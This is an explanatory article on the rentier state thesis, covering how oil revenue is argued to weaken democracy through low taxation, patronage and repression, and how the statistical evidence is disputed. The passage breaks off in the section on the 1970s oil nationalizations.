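# The rentier state thesis: why oil wealth is said to undermine democracy and citizens' rights

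## What a rentier state is and how the idea arose

The rentier state thesis is the claim in political science that a government funded by oil money rather than taxes has less need to answer to its people, and that oil wealth therefore makes democracy less likely or helps autocracies last. Whether oil also makes countries poor or slows their growth is a separate question, though writers on the subject have often conflated the two.

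In this literature, rent is the income from owning something scarce that exceeds the cost of producing it, where costs include a normal return on capital. If a barrel of oil sells for $70, and drilling, transport and the investors' normal return come to $15, the remaining $55 is rent. If the price rises to $90, the rent rises to $75, although nobody has worked harder or invested more. External rent is rent paid by foreign individuals, firms or governments. A rentier state relies largely on external rent, which the state receives directly and few of its people help to produce.

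Suppose that two states each spend $40 billion a year. The first raises the money by taxing 10 million workers an average of $4,000 each. The second sells 2 million barrels of oil a day and earns $55 of rent on each, or just over $40 billion a year. The first government needs millions of people to hold jobs, declare what they earn and hand over part of it. If one worker in ten stops paying, it loses $4 billion, which it has to recover by force, persuasion or offering something in return. The second government also depends on people, but most of them live abroad or work in the oilfields. It needs foreign buyers, a working oil company, some thousands of skilled staff (who may themselves be foreigners), and safe pipelines and ports. It loses no revenue if its teachers strike, but $7.3 billion a year if the world oil price falls by $10 a barrel. The example leaves out what a government needs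 besides money, such as soldiers who obey orders, and much of the later criticism of the thesis starts from that omission.

### Iran and the Arab oil states

The term "rentier state" is older than the thesis about oil and democracy. According to Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, economists in the early twentieth century used it for European countries that lent money to governments outside Europe. Lenin adopted the term in his pamphlet on imperialism, describing the rentier state as a state of "parasitic, decaying capitalism". A rentier in this sense was a creditor living on interest, and the term had no special connection with taxes or parliaments.

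Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning in 1970, in an essay on Iran's economic development. He defined it as a state that received substantial rents from abroad, including canal tolls and pipeline fees as well as oil revenue. He thought the years from about 1950 to 1956 marked a break in the economic history of the Middle East, after which Iran's growth had different sources. Most of the essay is about industry, but Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that it closes with a political remark. Mahdavy wrote that such governments could grow and pay for their activities without taxing their citizens, which made them independent of their citizens and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

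Nine years later a revolution overthrew the Shah of Iran, the country Mahdavy had studied. The sociologist Theda Skocpol attributed his fall partly to the same independence. Because the Shah relied on oil revenue, she wrote, he "did not rule through, or in alliance with, any independent social class". A government that doesn't need taxes is more independent of its citizens but may also have few defenders, and Mahdavy's remark does not settle which effect is larger.

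The remark became a theory in the 1980s, in a research project on the Arab state run by the Istituto Affari Internazionali, a research institute in Rome. In *Public Finance in the Arab Countries*, an early report from the project, Luciani and Beblawi (1986) described oil as by far the most important source of government finance in many Arab countries. Countries without oil shared in the oil wealth through subsidies from their neighbours, tolls on the Suez Canal and pipelines, and the wages that migrants sent home. *The Rentier State* (Istituto Affari Internazionali 1987), the volume that followed, treated this reliance on oil partly as a practical problem. The oil states would have to draw more of their revenue from production at home, and the volume's editors expected that this change might well alter domestic politics.

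The definition that most later writers adopted comes from a chapter by Hazem Beblawi, an Egyptian economist who then chaired his country's Export Development Bank. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, set four conditions:

1. Rent predominates in the economy. Every economy contains some rent, so how much is enough remains a matter of judgment.
2. The rent comes from abroad.
3. Only a few people take part in generating it, while the majority distribute it or use it.
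4. The government is its principal recipient.

The argument depends mostly on the second condition. A landlord who collects rent from farmers in his own country also lives without working, but the farmers must still grow the crop. Internal rent like this is paid by one group of citizens to another and depends on domestic producers. External rent, if there is enough of it, can support a whole economy without a strong productive sector. The third condition excludes countries whose large foreign earnings come from the work of many people, as in tourism. The fourth excludes migrants' remittances, which go to families. Beblawi thought the fourth condition followed from the third, because the few who controlled such wealth would either use it to seize political power or lose it to those who already held power.

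The listed criteria for a rentier state do not mention oil. Ross points out that they would cover many exporters of copper or diamonds, since minerals yield rents, states capture most of those rents, and mines employ few people. Exporters of coffee or cotton would not qualify, because farming employs many people and most of the export earnings go to private sellers.

The Arab oil states were nonetheless the model case. By Beblawi's figures, oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and at least 95 per cent of their exports, and added 60 to 80 per cent to their measured national product. No more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force produced and distributed it. He wrote that these states' budgets were spending programmes with almost no taxes on the population, and that citizens who paid virtually no tax demanded far less say in politics. He based this claim about political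 demands on the role of tax disputes in the early history of democracy, and had no measure of what Gulf citizens demanded.

Giacomo Luciani, the political economist who edited the volume with Beblawi, drew the same contrast in his chapter by dividing states according to what they must do to survive. A production state must tax its domestic economy, so its income rises and falls with that economy and it has a lasting reason to care about domestic production. An allocation state mainly distributes income from abroad. Gray's *Towards a Theory of ‘Late Rentierism’ in the Arab States* quotes Luciani's argument that allocation is the only relationship such states need to have with their economies, while all others "ride their domestic economies". Luciani added that an allocation state can do without an economic policy because it needs only a spending policy.

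This work gave rise to the slogan "no representation without taxation", which Smith and Waldner credit jointly to Luciani, Beblawi, Jacques Delacroix and Lisa Anderson. It reverses the complaint of the American colonists, who refused to pay taxes to a parliament in which they had no seats. The colonists were making a demand, whereas the reversed version is a factual claim that people will not gain representation where the state does not tax them. The history of tax revolts alone does not establish this claim, because taxation may have led to parliaments in some countries while people elsewhere won them by other means.

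Gray, a political scientist who studies the Gulf, objects that the early theory overstated how independent such a state is of its society. Rulers with oil still need a basic level of legitimacy, and they face young people who want good jobs, which handouts do not replace. The simple model also fails to explain why Kuwait has had an assertive parliament while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with much the same kind of income, have had almost no democratic institutions. Gray keeps the core of the idea, arguing that such governments must respond to society but can do so without becoming democratic. Luciani later wrote that he had never meant rent to be the sole or overwhelming explanation of politics in oil-producing countries.

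### Karl's petro-states and the case of Venezuela

Terry Lynn Karl, a specialist in Latin America, extended the argument beyond the Arab world. *The Paradox of Plenty* (Karl 1997) starts with the price boom of the 1970s. Oil rose from $3 to $10 a barrel in 1973 and reached $40 on the spot market after a second boom in 1980. Between 1970 and 1974, the revenues of governments in OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, grew elevenfold. Less than two decades later, by her account, every major oil producer in the developing world except Indonesia and the sparsely populated Arab states had suffered serious disorder in its bureaucracy and severe disruption of its political regime. Iran, Nigeria, Algeria and Venezuela had little in common besides oil, and Karl asked why they had ended up in such similar trouble.

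Economists' explanation was the "Dutch disease", in which a boom in one export damages farming and manufacturing. Karl thought this incomplete, because how badly a country suffers depends largely on what its government does, and economists could not explain why so many governments had done badly. In her own explanation, a developing country's leading export affects who holds property, which interest groups are strong and what part the state plays in the market, and these arrangements determine what the state can tax. The way the state collects and distributes money then shapes the incentives of everyone who deals with it and, in time, what ministers want. European states had raised their revenue at home, but states that entered the world economy later as commodity exporters could live on income from abroad. As a result, they lacked the coherent central administrations assumed in theories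 based on Europe.

Such institutions are hard to undo once they exist, a process Karl calls "lock-in". A government that spends a boom on ministries, subsidies and state companies also creates officials, contractors and customers who count on next year's budget. When the price drops, cutting spending means fighting all of them. Raising taxes requires a competent tax office and a public used to paying, and the country has had little reason to develop either. Borrowing until the price recovers looks easier. Karl rejects the charge that her theory makes this outcome inevitable. Leaders can still choose, but earlier decisions have made one course far more attractive than the rest. A war, a change of regime or an international crisis may break the pattern, and a country that had built a capable state before the export began need not follow it.

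Karl's prediction differs from Luciani's, although both begin with revenue. Luciani's allocation state is insulated from society and therefore fairly safe, whereas Karl's petro-state is rigid and breaks down when the money runs short. Karl lists the sparsely populated Arab monarchies as exceptions, and they are among the cases that inspired the original theory. Perhaps very large rents per citizen keep a state stable and moderate ones do not.

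Venezuela, the country at the centre of the book, fits the slogan badly. Military rule ended in 1958, and four decades of competitive elections followed. Smith and Waldner quote a 1987 article in which Karl called oil "the single most important factor" behind the conditions that brought down the military government and sustained a "pacted" democracy, one that rests on a bargain among the main parties and interests. Oil makes such a bargain easier to keep because politicians can reward business, unions and the army without taking from any of them.

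The bargain broke down after oil prices fell in the 1980s. In 1998, when oil was cheap, voters chose Hugo Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup six years earlier. A strike at the state oil company in 2002 and 2003 nearly halted exports, showing that an oil state still depends on the few people who run its oil industry. Chávez broke the strike, dismissed some 18,000 employees and took firm control of the company's income just before a long rise in oil prices. Output collapsed under Nicolás Maduro, who succeeded him in 2013. By 2020 it was well under 1 million barrels a day, down from about 3 million in the late 1990s. Maduro stayed in office by increasingly authoritarian means. After the 2024 presidential election, the electoral authority declared him the winner without publishing detailed results, while the opposition released tally sheets that showed its candidate far ahead.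 In January 2026, United States forces seized Maduro and took him to New York to face criminal charges, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president.

Oil money paid for a democracy and later for the government that dismantled it, and that government stayed in power after most of the money was gone. The rule that more oil means less democracy fits only the middle of this history. Karl's narrower claim, that oil revenue leaves a state unable to fund itself any other way, fits it better.

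### From case studies to a statistical test

By the late 1990s, scholars had illustrated the theory with many cases but had not tested it generally. Smith and Waldner note that the detailed studies of Middle Eastern countries did not compare rentier states with others. Nearly all the countries studied had long histories of autocratic rule, so the studies described oil as a source of stability and did not claim that it had caused autocracy. The Arabian Peninsula was also unusual in having no peasantry, no class of large landlords, tribal societies, and few state structures before the middle of the twentieth century. Any of these might explain its politics equally well. Broader studies of democracy were of little use because many left the region out. One influential team, led by the political scientist Adam Przeworski, excluded countries in which fuel made up more than half of exports, which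 removed six oil-rich states, all on the peninsula.

Ross tested whether the pattern held worldwide, using yearly data for 1971 to 1997 on sovereign states with more than 100,000 people. Each observation covers one country in one year. The main analysis uses 2,183 of a possible 3,752 observations and includes 113 of the 158 states.

He measured oil by the value of a country's fuel exports (petroleum, natural gas and coal) as a share of its gross domestic product, or GDP. In 1995 this share was about 46 per cent in Kuwait, 34 per cent in Saudi Arabia, 19 per cent in Venezuela and 6 per cent in Indonesia. The measure is easy to obtain but reflects rent only loosely. Lithuania, for example, ranks twenty-second on the list, although it produced little oil and mostly refined imported crude. The measure also differs from the share of government revenue that comes from oil, which was what Beblawi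 and Luciani had in mind. Smith and Waldner describe the change as a move from the rentier state to the rentier economy.

Ross measured democracy with the Polity score, a widely used rating of how democratic a country's institutions are. The 1998 version, by Ted Gurr and Keith Jaggers, gives each country two marks from 0 to 10, one for democratic features and one for autocratic features. Ross subtracted the autocracy mark from the democracy mark and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. A country with 2 for democracy and 6 for autocracy gets minus 4, which becomes 3 on the new scale.

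He then fitted an equation, which in words reads:

Democracy score = constant + b₁ × fuel exports/GDP + b₂ × other mineral exports/GDP + b₃ × log of income per person + b₄ × Muslim share of the population + b₅ × OECD membership + b₆ × democracy score five years earlier + an adjustment for each year

The coefficient b₁ tests the thesis. If it is negative, then among countries alike in every other term, those that relied more on fuel exports had lower democracy scores. The other terms are meant to rule out rival explanations. Rich countries tend to be more democratic, and many oil exporters have large Muslim populations, which earlier studies had linked with less democracy. Including membership in the OECD, a group of mostly Western industrial countries, guards against mistaking a difference between Western and other countries for an effect of oil. The adjustments for each year account for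 events that affected many countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War.

The figures for oil, minerals and income all come from five years before the democracy score, so the equation relates, for example, oil exports in 1985 to institutions in 1990. The delay makes it less likely that the results reflect the regime's influence on the oil figure rather than oil's influence on the regime. It cannot exclude this, since a country's reliance on oil changes slowly and a bad government may also stunt the rest of the economy, which raises oil's share. Including the earlier democracy score also means that the equation examines how far a country has moved over five years rather than how democratic it is, and it takes some account of each country's particular history.

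Ross added variables to test why oil might have this effect, whether through taxes and spending, repression or the kind of growth it brings. His design also changed the claim being tested. Mahdavy and Luciani had written about how governments that were already autocratic could stay that way, but a low Polity score can reflect either a democracy that has decayed or a dictatorship that has survived. Smith and Waldner observe that this kind of equation blurs the two, although oil could easily prolong dictatorships without ever having created one.

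## How oil revenue is said to weaken citizens: taxes, patronage and repression

Scholars have offered several reasons why oil might hold back democracy. A ruler with oil money can leave people untaxed, give them public jobs, keep them from forming independent groups, and pay soldiers and police to suppress anyone who still objects. Another explanation, which does not depend on what the ruler does, is that growth led by oil may not bring the changes in work and education that favour democracy elsewhere. All of these could be true at once, and case studies often do not distinguish between them.

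Ross tried to separate these explanations by adding measures to his equation, usually one at a time. If oil harms democracy only because oil states tax lightly, the oil coefficient should shrink to zero once the equation accounts for taxes, and it should shrink by less if low taxes are only part of the reason. Each added measure removed countries with missing data from the sample, and those that remained were richer, more democratic and more Western. Ross therefore reran each equation on the same reduced sample without the new measure. He called the results suggestive.

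| Effect | Measure added by Ross | Its association with democracy | Change in size of oil coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation | Personal and corporate taxes as a share of government revenue | Positive | 17% smaller |
| Spending | Government consumption as a share of GDP | Negative | 7% smaller |
| Group formation | Government activity as a share of GDP | Negative | No change |
| Repression | Military budget as a share of national product | Negative, marginal | 6% smaller |
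| Repression | Military personnel as a share of the labour force | Negative | 7% larger |

Even the largest of these changes leaves more than four-fifths of the association between oil and democracy unexplained.

### Taxes and the demand for a say

The argument about taxes rests on a reading of European history that Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* traces through the work of Charles Tilly, Douglass North and others. In the early modern period, war became too expensive for kings to fund from their own lands and the sale of offices, so they turned to regular taxes. Their subjects could hide their wealth, move it or delay payment. Kings who needed money therefore had reason to offer concessions, including a greater say in government, in return for their subjects' cooperation. On this reading, a ruler with oil never has to negotiate with his people because they have little to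 withhold from him.

Another version of the argument compares the taxes citizens pay with the services they receive. If a government spends all its tax and oil revenue on services, citizens receive (T + R)/T dollars of services for each dollar of tax, where T is tax revenue and R is oil revenue. A government that raises $40 billion in taxes and has no oil provides $1 of services per dollar of tax. One that raises $4 billion in taxes and $36 billion from oil provides $10.

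If officials steal or waste a share w of the budget, citizens receive (1 − w)(T + R)/T for each dollar of tax, which stays at $1 or more as long as w is no greater than R/(T + R). In the oil state that limit is 90 per cent. Officials could steal or waste $36 billion of the $40 billion and citizens would still get back as much as they had paid, whereas in the taxed state any theft or waste would leave them with less than they had paid. This argument depends on people judging the government against their own tax bills. Citizens who regard the oil as theirs would compare the services with the whole $40 billion and would tolerate much less theft and waste.

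In Ross's data, a rise of ten percentage points in taxes as a share of government revenue was associated with a democracy score about 0.2 points higher a year later, on a scale of 0 to 10. The association disappeared with a lag of two or three years, and Ross inferred that people respond to a tax rise right away or not at all. Such a pattern fits protest better than the slow growth of a parliament. The tax share also falls whenever oil revenue rises, even if nobody's tax bill changes, so the test cannot cleanly separate the effect of leaving citizens untaxed from the effect of having a rich government.

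The political scientist John Waterbury doubted that the European story applied to the Middle East. Ross quotes his objection that harsh taxation there had led to revolts, especially in the countryside, but never to pressure for democracy. A government that can collect taxes by force does not need to bargain with taxpayers. Jordan offers some counterevidence. Laurie Brand, another specialist in the region, argued that the country's loss of foreign aid and remittances in the 1980s increased the pressure for representation. Riots over rising fuel and food prices broke out in 1989, and later that year Jordan held its first general election since 1967. However, Jordanians were reacting more to the price rises than to a new demand for taxes.

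### Two field experiments

Comparisons between countries cannot show how taxpayers think, but two researchers have tried to study this directly. Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, worked with 1,863 randomly chosen adults in Blora, a poor farming district of Indonesia that produces oil and gas. Canvassers visited them at home in the three months before a local election in 2010 and paid them for their time. People in the tax group received 14,000 rupiah, about $1.40, then gave up 4,000 as a simulated tax. The canvasser added 6,000 rupiah from elsewhere to make a model public budget of 10,000. People in the windfall group received 10,000 rupiah, paid no tax, and saw a 10,000-rupiah budget that came mainly from central government transfers and natural resources. Both groups therefore had the same income and public budget, and only the source of the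 budget differed.

The simulated tax raised the share of people willing to monitor the district budget by five percentage points and the share who used a postcard to tell the incumbent they were dissatisfied by six points. It did not increase participation overall. Perhaps the 40 cents a canvasser had just given people was too little to get them to do anything demanding.

Paler also told a random half of the participants how the district really spent its money. About 30 per cent went on programmes and services for citizens, much less than most had believed. Learning this raised the share of people who thought worse of the government's performance by 44 points, with about the same rise in the windfall and tax groups. The windfall group was also spurred to act at least as much as the tax group. If people forgave the waste of oil money more readily than the waste of taxes, the windfall group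 should have reacted less. In 2022 Loomas and colleagues reran the data and code of the version Paler published in 2013. According to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications, they reproduced seven of its eight claims, four of them only approximately.

Weigel studied a real tax, a property tax that a provincial government in the Democratic Republic of Congo began collecting in 2016 across the city of Kananga, where almost nobody had paid it before. The government chose at random which of 356 neighbourhoods its collectors would visit first. They went from door to door, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for payment on the spot. Compliance rose from 0.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent. Residents could attend public meetings with officials or submit a written evaluation of the government, and the share who did either was about five percentage points higher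 in the taxed neighbourhoods, an increase of 31 per cent. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income. Weigel measured the effect an average of eight months after collection and found no sign of it fading, which fits poorly with Ross's finding that taxes matter only briefly.

People on the tax register were more likely to take part, but those who had paid the tax were no more likely to do so than those who had not. Weigel thinks bargaining explains this best, because people who had not yet paid could still hold out for something in return. One resident complained at a meeting about erosion in the neighbourhood and asked, "so why should we pay?" But payers also took part, and they had already given up that leverage. Some residents may have concluded from the collectors' visits that the government was more capable than they had thought, and so more worth addressing.

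These results support the part of the theory that concerns citizens. They don't show whether a government gives up any power in response, and in Kananga the government had organised the meetings. Alvarado (2024) raises doubt about how much the source of the money matters. A survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees varied both where the revenue came from and how far people felt they owned it. It was easier to make people feel that they owned taxes than mining fees, but low awareness of taxes weakened that feeling. This suggests that a tax people hardly notice may do little to make them watch the government.

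### New taxes and an old parliament in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies have begun to tax their people, mostly in ways that are easy to overlook. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates introduced a 5 per cent value added tax in 2018, and Saudi Arabia tripled its rate to 15 per cent in 2020. Oman followed with a 5 per cent tax in 2021. In June 2025 its sultan decreed the Gulf's first personal income tax, to begin in 2028. It will take 5 per cent of annual income above 42,000 rials (about $109,000), and the government expects about 1 per cent of the population to pay it. None of these rulers offered an elected body control of the budget in exchange. The theory's defenders can reply that the taxes are still small beside oil revenue, and that a sales tax falls on foreign residents as well as citizens. Even so, tripling the main tax that Saudis pay ought to have produced some bargaining, and little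 was visible.

Kuwait challenges the theory in a different way, because its citizens paid no income tax yet, from 1963, elected a National Assembly that could block laws, question ministers and force them out. Rulers suspended the assembly in 1976 and 1986. In May 2024 the emir, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved the newly elected assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He and the cabinet took over the power to make laws.

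So Kuwaitis had representation for decades without taxation. The way they lost it fits the theory better, because the emir did not need the deputies' consent to raise taxes and could send them home without endangering his income. The assembly did have one source of financial leverage, which was the state's wish to borrow. It had refused to renew a law on public debt, which kept the government from issuing new bonds after 2017. With the assembly gone, the government enacted such a law by decree in March 2025.

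### Jobs, land and the value of citizenship

Oil money can also reach citizens as income, through channels that Beblawi described in detail. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait wanted prominent families to have a stake in the new state, so the government bought their land at prices that bore little relation to its market value. Qatar and the Emirates later copied the practice. Most citizens who wanted a government job could get one, and many civil servants saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours. Laws also required foreign companies to sell through local agents, who took a share of each sale even if they did little work. Beblawi pictured the economy as layers of people living on rent, with the government at the top. A citizen who opposes the ruler under this arrangement risks a great deal, because his salary, his house and his brother's import licence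 may all depend on official goodwill.

Beblawi described citizenship as having become a financial asset. During Kuwait's stock market boom, the government reserved shares in new companies for citizens, and those who did not want their shares sold the right to buy them, using their citizenship certificates as proof. Sponsoring foreigners was a more lasting source of income. The law reserved most trades and professions for nationals, so a foreigner who wanted to practise one needed a citizen sponsor, or *kafil*, to lend his name in return for part of the proceeds.

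Sponsorship tied ordinary migrant workers' right to live in the country to a particular employer, and in several Gulf states they long needed that employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country. Governments have since loosened these rules to varying degrees. Migrants do most of the private sector's work, but they have no vote and no claim on the oil money, and an employer or official can have a troublesome worker sent home. The system also gives citizens a financial reason to keep political rights to themselves, since each new citizen would have a claim on the oil money too. This division complicates the idea that oil weakens "the people" as a whole, because citizens receive considerable benefits despite having little political power, while migrants have little of either.

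Ross measures the spending effect by government consumption, which includes public salaries but leaves out many of these favours, such as land purchases and cheap fuel. It also counts a teacher's pay the same whether she was hired on merit or through a relative. A rise of ten percentage points in government consumption was associated with a democracy score about 0.3 points lower, and the association was about as strong after three years as after one. Spending may therefore have a more lasting effect than taxes, although it accounts for less of the estimated effect of oil on democracy.

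Favours create resentment among people who do not receive them. *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition* (Okruhlik, 1999) uses Saudi Arabia as its main example. The ruling family directed contracts and official posts to people from Najd, its home region in the centre of the country, and moved banks and embassies there from the Hejaz in the west. Hejazi merchants responded by asserting their regional identity more strongly. The Shia of the Eastern Province worked in the oil industry but had few schools and hospitals, and their region received development money only after they rioted in 1979 and 1980. When oil revenue fell in the mid-1980s, the government cut most projects but kept funding Islamic universities to shore up its religious standing. By the early 1990s, these universities had a quarter of all students and had become centres of opposition. Citizens had also come to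 see free services as a right, so they were no longer very grateful for them.

Okruhlik concludes that rulers' choices about spending matter more than the oil money itself. The evidence counts against any simple claim that rent buys loyalty. But the Saudi monarchy outlasted all of these challenges without giving up power, and it kept spending when it felt threatened. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, King Abdullah announced some $130 billion in new benefits, including housing, higher pay and 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry, which served as both patronage and policing.

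### Business and independent groups

The group-formation effect draws on two older theories. Barrington Moore argued that an independent business class helped bring democracy to England and France, and Robert Putnam argued that clubs, unions and other associations made governments work better. If everyone with money depends on the state for it, such a class and such associations may both fail to develop. Specialists disagree about whether rulers intend this. Ruth First found no consistent policy against a business class in Libya, where the state's own ventures left it little room. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civic bodies and replaced them with compliant ones.

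Ross had no good data on associations, so he used the government's share of the economy as a proxy. Countries with larger governments tended to move less towards democracy, but controlling for government size did not change the oil coefficient. By his own test, this gives no evidence that oil hinders democracy by preventing independent groups from forming, although he considered the result consistent with the theory. A large state may still leave plenty of room for independent groups, as Scandinavia's unions show.

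The richest oil states do not seem to be the hardest on private business. Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2019), in *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?*, argue that rulers consider whether businesspeople might finance a revolt. In their account, citizens in Qatar or Kuwait are too comfortable to take the risk, and firms have too much to lose. In a country such as Algeria or Iraq, with more modest oil income per person, rulers see a wealthy private sector as a threat and hold it back. Where oil is scarce, rulers again have reason to encourage business. This pattern matches the Middle Eastern cases that prompted the argument, but it concerns only property and investment. A merchant with secure property may still have no vote. In Saudi Arabia, Okruhlik describes merchants debating corruption, schools and the law in the state-created chambers of commerce because no other arena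 was open.

### Repression and the fall of the Shah

Oil could strengthen repression in two ways. It pays for weapons, informers and guards, and it removes a financial reason not to abuse citizens. A government that lives on taxes loses revenue when it jails or kills taxpayers, and those who remain may become less willing to pay. With oil revenue, a government avoids both problems, though it still risks provoking a revolt later.

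Ross found that countries more reliant on oil exports spent more of their national product on the military but did not have significantly more soldiers. Military spending was only marginally linked to lower democracy scores. The extra money might have gone to better weapons, or to better pay to keep officers loyal. Military spending is also a poor measure of repression, since a fighter jet bought to deter a neighbour adds more to the total than a network of informers. Ross checked whether ethnic tension explained the pattern and found that it did not, but his test did not include a measure of foreign threats.

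Among 141 states between 1977 and 1999, those that earned more than a third of their export revenue from fuel had worse records of killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment, even after allowing for democracy, income, war and dissent. The differences were moderate. On a scale from 0 to 8, where 8 is the worst, exporting oil raised the chance of a score of 4 by about six percentage points and hardly changed the chance of an 8. Measuring oil and gas income per person instead gave similar results, but these weakened after accounting for the Middle East. The link between oil and abuse is therefore better supported than the link through military budgets, though the data end in 1999.

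Iran shows how repression paid for with oil can fail. The Shah, whose government Skocpol called a "rentier absolutist state", had spent heavily on his army. In autumn 1978, with mass protests already under way, oilfield and refinery workers went on strike. Output fell from more than 5 million barrels a day to well under 2 million within weeks, and exports had stopped by the end of the year. The Shah left the country in January 1979. On 11 February the army declared itself neutral and the government he had left behind collapsed.

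The few Iranians who produced the oil had enormous leverage once they acted together. The government had bought tanks and aircraft, but this did not ensure that conscripts would keep firing on crowds.

### Women's work and the revised theory

The modernization effect had the least support in Ross's tests. He tried eleven indicators of jobs, education, health, media and urbanization. Education, life expectancy, television ownership and urbanization had no significant link with democracy once he controlled for income, and telephones had a negative link. The kinds of work people did were related to democracy, but the evidence that oil affected them was weak and partly contradictory.

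In 2008 Ross argued that oil also weakens women's political influence by keeping them out of paid work. In his account, an oil boom pushes up wages and the exchange rate, which drives out garment factories and similar exporters that give women in many countries their first jobs outside the home. Government handouts and higher wages for men also reduce a family's need for a second income. Women who stay at home have fewer chances to organise, and politicians have less reason to heed them. He found that oil income was associated with fewer women in the labour force and in parliament, and he contrasted Algeria with Morocco and Tunisia, whose textile industries employed many women. Critics replied that family law and kinship explained the differences better. Government policy also has a large effect. In Saudi Arabia, women's participation in the labour force roughly doubled in the five years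 after 2017 as the government lifted legal restrictions, even though oil remained its main source of revenue.

Ross's book *The Oil Curse* (2012) reorganised the explanation around the scale, source, stability and secrecy of oil revenue. Oil gives governments unusually large budgets, and the money does not come from taxes. It rises and falls with prices and output, which makes planning hard. Governments can also hide much of it, for instance in the accounts of state oil companies. Secrecy helps explain why citizens might compare the services they receive with the taxes they pay, since they may be unable to judge the government against its full income even if they want to. If they see $4 billion in taxes and $8 billion in services, the government looks generous, even though another $32 billion has gone elsewhere. Paler's experiment fits this account, since people in the windfall group reacted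 strongly once they learned where the money went.

A rival group of theories starts from the ruler's motives. Oil makes office more valuable, so a ruler will spend more to keep it, and patronage and repression could then increase whether taxes are high or low. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, describes the statistical support for the rentier mechanism in his own book as "somewhat fragile", perhaps because data are inaccurate or missing. Governments that hide their oil revenue from citizens also hide it from researchers, so the correlations could look weak either because secrecy is important or because the mechanism itself is weak.

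## Does oil wealth cause authoritarian rule?

Ross's 2001 study compared countries' democracy scores, on a scale of 0 to 10, with their fuel exports five years earlier. Other things being equal, each extra percentage point of GDP from fuel exports went with a score 0.0346 points lower. The standard deviation of fuel exports, a measure of how widely countries differ, was about 14.1 percentage points. A rise of that size went with a score 0.49 points lower, which is about one step on Polity's original scale of –10 to 10. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria would lose about 1.5 points on the 0 to 10 scale, which is not enough to turn a secure democracy into a dictatorship.

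The effect of a new oil field is more complicated because oil also raises income, and in this equation richer countries are more democratic. A country of 20 million people with an average income of $1,720, the mean in Ross's sample, has an economy of $34.4 billion. If a new field exports $10 billion of oil a year, the economy grows to $44.4 billion, and oil makes up 22.5 per cent of it. That share lowers the democracy score by 0.78 points (22.5 × 0.0346), while the higher income raises it by 0.24, so the net fall is 0.54 points.

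In a country with an average income of $800, the same field would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points, and at $8,000 by only 0.16. Ross thought this fitted the experience of Norway, Britain and the United States, where large discoveries had done democracy no visible harm. But much of the pattern arises because he measured oil as a share of the economy. The equation applies the same coefficient to every country, and $10 billion is a smaller share of a richer economy. It does not test whether wealth protects democracy from the effects of oil in any other way.

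Exports of other minerals were also associated with less democracy, while exports of food and other farm products were not. That fits the theory, which applies to minerals but not to crops. In his 2015 review, however, Ross reported that petroleum was the only resource that later studies had consistently linked with less democracy.

### Comparing each country with itself

Ross's 2001 estimate depends heavily on the Arabian Peninsula. When he added a variable for its seven states, the oil coefficient shrank by about 60 per cent, to –0.0138, though it remained statistically significant. Being on the peninsula was associated with a democracy score 3.74 points lower, far more than the estimated effect of oil in any country. The effects of oil and region are hard to separate, because most of these states export a great deal of oil and nearly all are monarchies with similar histories.

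Ross reports a more damaging result in a footnote. When he reran the equation with country fixed effects, a method that removes lasting differences between countries and so compares each country with itself over time, oil was no longer statistically significant.

Suppose Saudi Arabia always scores close to 0 for democracy and Denmark always scores 10. An ordinary comparison between countries treats that gap as possible evidence about oil. With fixed effects, the researcher subtracts each country's average and asks whether Saudi Arabia is less democratic in years when it has more oil income than usual. This removes the influence of geography, colonial history and anything else that stays constant. It also discards much of the evidence that oil states could provide, because their oil income is nearly always high and their institutions rarely change.

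In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that only this kind of comparison could test the theory. They suggested that a weak state might explain both autocracy and reliance on oil. A country whose government cannot enforce contracts or collect taxes will have few factories and little non-oil revenue, so any oil will make up a large share of its economy and budget. The same weakness may keep the country autocratic, in which case oil would accompany authoritarian rule without causing it.

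Haber and Menaldo used data from 1800 to 2006 to plot the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Only eight showed a pattern resembling a resource curse. In 19, democracy and resource wealth tended to rise together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

Their main regression covered 163 countries and used oil income per person, which, unlike oil's share of GDP, is not inflated when the rest of the economy is weak. Oil had a small positive effect on democracy. On a 0–100 version of the Polity score, an extra $1,000 of oil income per person raised the following year's change in the score by 0.055 points. In the model, a country's score closes 8.7 per cent of the gap to its long-run level each year, so the eventual gain is 0.055/0.087, or about 0.6 points. That is too small for people living in the country to notice, but it is in the opposite direction to the one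 the thesis predicts.

### The nationalizations of the 1970s

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that Haber and Menaldo were right about most of the period but wrong about recent decades. In 1918, Mexico became the first country to produce $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 dollars. Only four countries were above that level in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Most of the two centuries of data therefore contain little information about oil's effect on government.

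Even governments that had oil received little of the rent at first. A few Western companies, the Seven Sisters, controlled production in most of the exporting countries, as well as shipping and marketing. They had very favourable contracts and could shift profits abroad by selling crude cheaply to their own subsidiaries there. In the 1970s the exporters took over these companies' assets or forced them to accept new terms, and expropriations peaked between 1973 and 1976. Andersen and Ross cite one estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

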